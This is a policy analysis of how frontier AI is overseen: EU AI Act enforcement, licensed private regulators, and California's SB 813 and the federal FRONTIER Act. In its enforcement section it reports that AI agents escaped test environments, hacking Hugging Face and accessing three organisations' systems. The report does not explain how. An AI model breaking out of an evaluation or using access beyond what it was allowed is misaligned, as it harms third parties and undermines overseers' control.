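Twitter, which Musk had bought and would soon rename X, left the EU's disinformation code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that its legal obligations remained. The Commission did enforce them, but slowly. It opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The fine was for misleading blue check marks on accounts, an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The code had also covered the last two.

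The fine did not restore everything X had given up. For example, the code called for platforms to work with fact-checkers, which the Act does not specifically require. Staying in the code did not guarantee fact-checking either. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. That July, the code became a formal code of conduct under the Act.

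The AI code was backed by law from the start, so a developer that leaves it is still bound by Article 55. It would escape only the commitments that are more specific than the law. For example, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of two, five, ten or fifteen days. If a company left the code and took three weeks to report a hack, the Commission would have to argue that three weeks was an undue delay.

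### Complaints that the code is too weak and too heavy

Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafting. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer ways to influence the text.

Some changes to the text did ease the demands on companies. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something definite to measure. The Commission itself had criticised the first disinformation code partly for lacking good indicators. The third draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns, which the final version includes only as one example of a healthy risk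 culture. Campaigners objected when the third draft moved discrimination to a list of optional risks.

There are reasonable replies. The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments to replace the indicators. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 to ten mainly because the drafters merged some of them. EU whistleblower law protects workers whatever the code contains. The final text also requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, although these are not automatically included as the four main risks are. In a statement on the final text, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

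Lobbying may not have caused these changes, since drafters can have good reasons to simplify a text. But developers had more to gain from the process than anyone else and knew more about the subject, which made their influence hard to resist, even for independent experts.

Industry complains that the rules cost too much. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports the argument that companies will have to hire lawyers instead of engineers. He thinks some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets, and that the delay might be worth it.

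The code addresses this complaint in several ways. Developers can use lighter tests during training, reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and refer to reports they have already given the AI Office. Smaller companies can provide less detail. Companies can also use more efficient methods they find, if these achieve the same level of safety. The leading developers already had frameworks before the code existed, so they did not have to start from scratch.

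Both complaints could be right, because the code requires a great deal of documentation but leaves the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the company. Nursing homes fell into ritualism under similar conditions. The random samples of test results help guard against this, since officials can check the company's description of the results against them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

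The Act's duties applied to new models from August 2025, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

Before that date, officials relied on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026. Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos, a model with worrying hacking abilities, after four or five meetings.

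The AI Office can now demand information under Article 91 and run its own tests on a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million, far more than the maximum for a violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

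These powers give the AI Office most of the steps in an enforcement pyramid, including the middle ones that California and New York lack. It can also stop the use of a dangerous model, which Ayres and Braithwaite's gradual approach requires. But it has to know about the danger in time, and developers do not need its permission to release a model.

It is harder to judge whether the AI Office has enough people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of them work on AI safety. That is not a tiny number to oversee a handful of developers, but each developer may release several models a year, and the AI Office must compete with them for experts. It can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists and, as Bertuzzi reports, plans to use outside AI safety firms. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained to Bertuzzi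 about the AI Office's "lack of capacities".

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias that all the companies that received the safety questions had answered by November.

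### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The AI Office's first big case concerns models that escaped from tests. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had accessed the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) explains that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had by mistake connected an exercise that was meant to be simulated to the real internet.

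Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. It sent both companies further questions on 6 November and received their replies on 24 November.

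In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

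The case has already tested the system for reporting incidents. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported theirs, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

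OpenAI's August technical report on the hack says that the company discovered on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible. Under the code's five-day deadline, a first report would have been due by 25 July. Virkkunen did not tell ECO when this first report arrived. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, so the public knew about the attack before OpenAI discovered its probable role.

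The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official told reporters that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts that this broad reading will cause legal battles.

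Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The code is clearer, because signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more than the Act can require of them. Meta's complaint that the code went beyond the law would then be partly correct, though this may be one of the code's best features for the public.

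If the official is right that the rules apply only once a model escapes, nobody outside the company has to check that the test environment is secure. The oil-spill rule in Braithwaite's article had the same fault, because it provided for reviews only after a spill. But the Commission's August questions covered model security, so in practice the AI Office may look at security earlier than the official suggested.

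### How far the code prevents mutual deferral

The code assigns tasks to particular people better than California's law does. A signatory has to name the executives responsible for each part of the work and justify every release in writing. The AI Office can test the model and challenge the justification, but it has no duty to do so before release. A developer could take the office's silence as a sign that the model was safe enough, while officials assumed that a company with so many evaluators and committees must have been careful. Each of the three organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case made a similar mistake.

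The lack of formal approval does have one advantage over Braithwaite's model. If something goes wrong, a developer can't cite official approval as a defense and still has to show that its own assessment was good enough.

The AI Office sees much more than any American state does, including unredacted frameworks and model reports. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, with sensitive details removed, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders will therefore find it difficult to tell whether the AI Office is reading the reports carefully. They can send it information through what Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* calls a Whistleblower Tool, but they would be reporting to the same body that might be failing to act. The code gives no public-interest group the role it would have under Ayres and Braithwaite's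 tripartism.

Developers now have a serious financial reason to comply. In Tsebelis's inspection game, though, a large fine achieved little unless the state could check compliance easily. The new powers make checking easier, because companies must answer questions that officials would otherwise have to investigate themselves, but political pressure makes it harder. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the American government might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had with the EU's rules on digital markets. The Irish Times reports similar complaints from Washington about the fines on X and others.

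Officials may start a trade dispute if they open a case against OpenAI, but if they leave a model report unread they will probably hear nothing about it until there is an accident. The AI Office has been fairly active so far. It made its first requests in the month it gained its powers, though these responded to hacks that were already in the news. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in August that enforcement "should not be headline-driven", because she worried that discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights would be neglected. Headline-driven enforcement would also leave officials poorly prepared for a model whose dangers had not yet been reported.

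## How a market of licensed private regulators is meant to work

The EU's AI Office has to compete for experts with the companies it oversees. In a regulatory market, private regulators would employ most of the experts and do most of the checking, and the government would supervise those regulators. Hadfield and Clark first proposed this for AI in 2019, and their 2026 version explains how the parts would work together.

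### From a target to a licence

1. The government chooses an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe.
2. Private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profit organisations, apply for licences. Each must show that its methods would achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires AI developers to sign a contract with a licensed regulator by a certain date. Developers choose which one, and can switch later.
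4. The regulator turns the outcome into specific requirements, checks whether the developer meets them and can fine it if it doesn't.
5. The government audits the results. In banking, for example, it could take a random sample of transactions from the banks that one regulator oversees and see how much money laundering got through.
6. If the results are poor, the government can put conditions on the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

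Hadfield explains that a developer in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government. Developers without a regulator face penalties.

Developers are meant to compare regulators on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they deliver, because every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcome. Competition should therefore make a given level of safety cheaper.

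The market should also attract money and engineers to inventing better checks, which Hadfield and Clark consider the main reason to have one. They cite a 2024 Georgetown University estimate that only 2% of AI research is about safety. To check self-driving cars, for example, a regulator might take data directly from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash. Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants would ever build such tools, because governments are bad at taking the financial risks that invention requires. This seems too pessimistic given Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body created to evaluate AI models, though the institute does not have to make a profit or persuade anyone to buy its tests.

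The same regulators could work in many countries. Suppose one regulator of facial recognition inspects the data used to train a system, another runs statistical tests on the system's results, and a third asks a panel of ordinary people whether the system treats different groups fairly. Each country could license only the methods it trusts, and a company could pick a regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell. Governments would not have to agree on one set of rules, which the United States and China are unlikely to do.

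### Why a firm might not get the most lenient regulator

Developers would presumably prefer a lenient regulator. The licence is meant to keep regulators from going easy on developers to win business, since a regulator that does so can lose its licence and, with it, all its clients. Its competitors also have a reason to report it. Hadfield and Clark expect the government's job to become easier, since it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

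That argument suits banking or hiring software better than frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. Six companies would not be much better. If three regulators had two clients each, losing one client would cost a regulator half its income, and it might fear that more than a government audit. The government would also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two regulators were left to take over the work. Operating internationally would not add many clients, because the leading developers already sell their models around the world.

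The suggested remedies are limits on market share and rules that make it easy for developers to switch regulators. Easy switching keeps regulators efficient, but it also lets a developer leave a strict one.

The precedents are only partial. Banks already buy software from private vendors to help them comply with financial rules, a business that grew quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies already bring in outside groups, including the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, to test their models. Hadfield also points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission approves its rules instead of measuring its results. None of these examples combines competition, public targets and the threat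 of losing a licence. Hadfield and Clark also cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about weak supervision.

### Showing that a catastrophe has not become more likely

The design depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator has achieved the outcome. This is fairly easy for cars. A fleet that averages one injury crash per million miles will have about 100 crashes over 100 million miles, which is enough to estimate its crash rate to within about 20%.

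Hadfield's goal for biological weapons is that a model should not make a non-state actor more likely to develop one than existing non-AI tools do. This goal is much harder to check. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year without AI, and a badly checked model doubles it. The chance of ten years without an attack would still be 82%, compared with 90% if the model made no difference. To show with 95% confidence, from the record of attacks alone, that the risk was no higher than 1% a year, a regulator would need about 300 years without an attack.

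The regulator would therefore need indirect evidence, such as an experiment. It could recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only textbooks and the internet, and ask everyone to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a pathogen. Suppose one person in ten succeeds without the model, and the government will accept an increase of less than five percentage points. Even if the model gives no help, the regulator needs about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the increase is below that limit. If the limit is one percentage point, it needs more than 11,000 in each group. A trial that large could easily take longer than the model stays at the frontier.

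The regulator could also try to break the model's safeguards. If 3,000 attempts to get forbidden help all fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. But a real attacker may try a method the testers didn't think of. Neither kind of test measures the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether they can get the materials.

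Hadfield and Clark deal with this in their own example by relying on expert judgment. The government would appoint experts to license red-teaming companies, and a company would qualify if its work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to attempts to extract help with biological weapons. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they inspected the companies' methods and performance. More specific requirements or measurements could follow.

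That is a sensible way to start, but it loses much of the design's appeal. Hadfield argues that officials can evaluate performance without knowing the right method for achieving it. With a rare catastrophe there is almost no performance to evaluate, so the experts have to judge the method, which requires much of the knowledge the market was supposed to supply.

The government could still set a target for something it can measure, such as the result of the laboratory experiment. Elected politicians could then decide whether to accept an increase of one percentage point or five, which would reduce the democratic deficit. But regulators would compete to pass that test as cheaply as possible, even if it was a poor guide to the danger.

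### Dean Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his main inspirations but would make participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer that joined one would have an audit every year. In return, it would get a safe harbour from tort liability, meaning people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue it for damages.

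A developer would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if it broke its private regulator's rules. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. If an agent escaped from an internal test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, that company could still sue.

Ball argues for the safe harbour on the grounds that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would likewise be unreasonable to hold AI developers responsible for everything people do with the technology. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them.

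The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because many of the industries with this protection are, as Ball notes, among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas an AI developer would get similar protection from a body it had chosen. The safe harbour also removes one of the developer's existing reasons to be careful. In the inspection game described earlier, a firm that bore 10 of the harm from neglect took care if the chance of an audit was above 25%. If it bore none of the harm, the chance would have to be above 50%. Private audits would therefore have to deter neglect more strongly than the state's to produce the same amount of care.

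| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| **Must developers take part?** | Yes | No |
| **What do they gain?** | Good standing with the government | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others |
| **Who decides how much safety is enough?** | The government, by setting outcomes | Mainly the private body, whose competence and independence a commission checks |
| **What if a private regulator loses its licence?** | Its clients have to find another | All its clients lose their protection |

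The last row is Ball's answer to lenient regulators. If one developer's model causes a disaster because the regulator was careless, all of that regulator's other clients can be sued too. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency.

This could work well as long as the threat of revocation is believable. But if most frontier developers had joined the same body, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might never dare to do it. Ayres and Braithwaite described the same problem with a broadcasting regulator whose only power was to take stations off the air. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

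Ball also offers weaker forms of protection. The safe harbour could stop at a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. Or it could become a rebuttable presumption, in which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Either would leave developers with more to lose from a catastrophe, though he expects fewer might join.

His commission would have no broad power to make rules, although lawmakers could set numerical targets once they had enough data on real harms. Until then, private bodies would decide how much risk was acceptable, so his scheme does much less to correct the democratic deficit than Hadfield and Clark's does.

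### A model of how to pay private regulators

A private regulator could save money by doing its job badly. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how a government could pay regulators so that they prefer to do the job well. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy peers who are doing better and occasionally try something new, instead of working out the best strategy in advance.

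The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The government sets the rule for paying regulators but is not a player. Each regulator first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money before any government payment. A low-quality regulator breaks even and never catches an unsafe company.

The companies see what kind of regulator they have, and then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company either always acts safely, always acts unsafely, or acts safely only if its regulator is high-quality. In the main example, an unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one.

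With these figures, companies without a regulator cut corners unless the risk of disaster is nearly 80%. As a group, they would be better off taking care once the risk passed about a third, but each fears losing the race. Bova and colleagues call the range between those two levels the "dilemma zone". A high-quality regulator removes almost all of this zone, because companies then take care once the risk is a little over a third.

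The question is whether regulators will pay for quality. Bova and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding them. A *bounty* pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. With a payment of 1.2, regulators make the following profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
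|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Always unsafe** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Safe only with a high-quality regulator** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

(The figure of −0.57 is so low because a regulator facing two unsafe companies has to catch both to keep its money, which happens 36% of the time.)

The bottom row matters most, since a company that can see how good its regulator is has good reason to be safe only when the regulator is high-quality. Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator deters its clients from cutting corners, so it has nobody to catch and earns nothing. In the long run no regulator invests in quality, and companies in the dilemma zone go on cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while the low-quality one loses its payment because its clients are unsafe. The government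 has to pay only slightly more than 1, the extra cost of high-quality regulation.

The bounty looks somewhat less effective than it could be because it is set too low. A payment of 1.2 with a 60% chance of success is worth 0.72 on average, which would not cover the cost of quality even if every company were unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it, but companies would then become safe and the regulators would lose that income again.

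Tsebelis reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rewarding inspectors. In his game, firms neglected fewer precautions when inspectors gained more from finding neglect. The results differ because his firms had to guess whether an inspector was coming, so an inspector always had some chance of catching neglect, whereas companies in this model know what they are facing before they decide. That seems more realistic for a developer that has signed a contract with its regulator and met the staff, although surprise inspections could restore some of the uncertainty.

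Vigilant incentives also have a weakness. If companies come to always behave safely, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Regulators then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. As a result, many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone choose high quality.

Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that regulates companies directly and catches just as many unsafe ones. The government is better at preventing unsafe behaviour because it never stops trying. It does worse when the risk is so low that society would prefer companies to move quickly, because it still slows them down. Private regulators tend to give up in those cases because they can't earn their payment, which Bova and colleagues count as an advantage.

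The advantage mostly disappears for severe risks from frontier AI. The basic model assumes that a disaster harms only the company responsible. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to the public, they find that slowing companies down too much is no longer an important concern. The case for a market then depends on private regulators detecting more than a government could, but the comparison assumes that both have the same detection rate.

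Several other assumptions limit what the model can tell a legislature:

- **Companies do not choose their regulators.** The model matches them, so it cannot show whether they would pick lenient ones. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more for a favourable evaluation.
- **The government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator misses.** Suppose instead that it discovers only one in ten. A low-quality regulator would then usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to be above 10, instead of above 1, to make quality worthwhile.
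- **Nobody bribes or befriends a regulator.** Bova and colleagues discuss capture but leave it out of the mathematics. They warn that the prize for being first to market could be bigger than anything the government offers.
- **Companies do not take account of harm to outsiders.** A 60% detection rate would leave companies unsafe if their own risk of disaster was 5%, however much the public stood to lose. On the model's figures, the rate would have to rise to about 75% to keep them careful at any level of risk.
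- **Players learn by imitation.** Bova and colleagues admit that this may suit large, forward-looking companies less well than small ones.

The threat of losing a licence works much like a vigilant incentive, because a regulator keeps its income from clients until the government finds that it has failed. A government should avoid paying or ranking regulators by how many violations they find. Bova and colleagues add that bounties would tempt regulators to exaggerate faults and would antagonise the safety staff inside AI companies, whose cooperation regulators need.

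### What the government would have to supply

In April 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto research centre whose first director was Gillian Hadfield, brought together 33 experts for a workshop to work out what a real regulatory market would need. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises the resulting report.

The participants found that governments lacked clear goals for safe AI, enough technical expertise and quick enough procedures for overseeing private regulators. They also found that the market lacked licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance, and that nobody had run pilot projects to test how licensing and evaluation would work in practice.

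Most of the parts still missing from this market are the government's to supply, while the private side is further along. The Schwartz Reisman Institute cites TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company that worked with an outside firm, Armilla AI, to test its customer-service chatbot for accuracy and bias. But TELUS did this without a government-set target or a licensed regulator, so the example shows only that companies will sometimes buy tests. The institute says the question now is how to make the model work, not whether it can, which seems premature because nobody has yet run the pilots it recommends.

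Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, list four things that only governments can provide:

- **Legitimacy.** A private body's standard represents its members, not the public.
- **Minimum standards for everyone.** Voluntary standards apply only to companies that accept them, and a careless competitor can undercut the others.
- **Liability rules.** Unless the law says who is responsible for harm, a bad report from a private regulator may have no consequences.
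- **Licences.** The power to withdraw a licence is what separates an accredited regulator from an industry policing itself.

Their history supports this reasonably well. American railways agreed among themselves on time zones and track gauges, and engineers agreed on technical standards for the internet. These were coordination problems, in which every company gained from following the same rule. But the internet's private bodies could not deal with harmful content or misinformation. Private fire codes have legal force because state officials adopt them.

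Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private bodies that assess AI developers or their models. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. Hadfield and Freedman present IVOs as a way to combine public goals with private expertise. A bill in Ohio would give developers that use an IVO a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. But Hadfield and Freedman's second point is an argument against any voluntary version, because a reckless developer willing to risk lawsuits could stay outside the system and release models with no private regulator.

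They also warn that industry self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by making it look as though someone is already in charge. This is the government's side of mutual deferral. A market of licensed regulators could have the same effect if officials issued licences and then stopped watching the regulators.

### Mutual deferral with three parties

Hadfield and Clark's design assigns nearly every task to a specific party. The government chooses the outcome, the private regulator designs and runs the tests, and the developer meets the requirements. This division is clearer than the one in the EU's code, under which developers still choose their own limits on risk. The exception is a rare catastrophe, where nobody can measure the outcome and a group of experts must judge it, relying partly on information from the regulators.

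Adding a third party also creates new ways for each party to defer to another. A developer could treat its regulator's approval as proof that a model was safe. The regulator could assume its methods were good enough because the government had licensed it, while officials could assume the regulator would have noticed any problem. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed in much the same way.

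Officials should be able to see more of what is happening than they do now, because they can require a regulator to share data as a condition of its licence. Rival regulators may also report each other's failings to them. The public would find it harder to see whether officials were doing their job. The design has no equivalent of the public-interest group that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to take part in regulation, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that adding another layer of organisations could make regulation more opaque.

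Developers face penalties if they break their regulator's rules, and regulators lose their business if the government finds that they have failed, but a government that stops auditing faces no similar consequence. Hadfield writes that the integrity of the regulatory model "rests entirely" on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators, and Hadfield and Clark admit that their design can't make up for a lack of political will. If a legislature cut the audit budget, developers would go on paying their regulators and the regulators would go on approving AI models, so voters might not notice.

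## Laws and bills that create licensed AI verifiers

Legislators have begun to create licences for private AI verifiers, but have so far adopted only parts of the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark designed. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state license independent verification organisations (IVOs) but does not require anyone to hire them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the very largest developers to hire one and would let the federal government halt a dangerous model.

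| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must use a verifier?** | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| **Who licenses it?** | California's Government Operations Agency | An under secretary in the US Commerce Department |
| **Who pays?** | The company under assessment may, at market rates | Presumably the developer, which has to hire the verifier |
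| **What does a good report earn?** | Evidence the developer can use in court | No legal protection |
| **What does a bad one trigger?** | Nothing automatic | A written reply and a public summary, plus a referral to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if the danger is imminent |

### California's designated verifiers

The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can become a designated IVO and how it can lose the designation. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also have a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers that, for example, mislead it in their applications, keep poor records or let their cybersecurity lapse. Each verifier will report to the agency and the legislature every year on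 its methods and any relevant change in its funding.

No company has to hire a verifier, and a verifier can't order a company to change anything. California also hasn't set a level of safety for verifiers to aim at. The law keeps two parts of Hadfield and Clark's design, the private verifiers and the public body that can remove their status, but drops most of what was supposed to make the market work. This makes it closer to accrediting a profession than to the market they proposed. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

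Accreditation could still be useful. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and a list of designated assessors would help the public tell rigorous assessments from lenient ones. But a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to request one, a weakness Hadfield and Freedman see in voluntary standards generally. The agency may also struggle to judge specialists in frontier AI, since the law provides no new money and, unlike an earlier version, does not let it charge applicants a fee.

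### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that older commentary effectively describes a different bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the successive versions. Under an early version, California's attorney general would have chosen private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and decertified any that stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, much like the weaker form of Ball's safe harbour.

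The next version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, renamed the private bodies IVOs and removed the presumption. Later drafts would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a separate bill to create a registry of AI auditors, also became law. Unlike registration, designation is meant to show that a verifier is competent. Legislators eventually dropped both the commission and the AB 1405 condition, so the Government Operations Agency can designate verifiers whether or not the registry exists.

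Very little of the shield remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The judge or jury decides how much weight to give the audit. The victim can also use it, for instance if the developer ignored the verifier's warning about the fault that caused the harm.

Under the final law, developers keep nearly all of the incentive to be careful that lawsuits give them. They have much less incentive to hire a verifier than under the early version, which would have given them legal protection for participating. The final law doesn't require them to participate and offers them little for doing so.

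Other states are moving cautiously. A 2026 Connecticut act sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia has chosen to study the idea first. The pilot is more promising because it could provide the practical test that the Schwartz Reisman workshop found missing.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill sets three tiers of duties for companies, and a company in a higher tier must also meet every duty of the tiers below.

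| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large frontier developer** | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework; have a yearly audit; report regularly on risks from models used inside the company |
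| **Very large frontier developer** | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO |

A company must meet both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor a verifier, however dangerous its models were. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even though better training methods will probably let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

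### From framework to referral

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and then reviews them at least once a year.
2. Large developers have a year from enactment to publish a framework. They can change it later without permission, but must publish their reasons for any significant change within 30 days.
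3. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework. This auditor does not need a licence.
4. A very large developer also hires a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any faults, and the verifier has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
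6. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill fills the gap that ARI criticised in state laws by having a verifier judge whether the framework is good enough. Sending the report to both parties at once makes it harder for the developer to have it toned down first. The verifier must also examine models the company uses only internally, which matters because a model can do harm before its release.

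The bill borrows most from Hadfield and Clark in its licensing process. An applicant proposes its own tests and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions, as in Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons.

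The timetable is slow, because developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for granting that licence, so the duty would never begin if the under secretary licensed no one. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

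Competition might also be weak, because the top tier would contain few clients and the first licensed verifier could be their only option for a while. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

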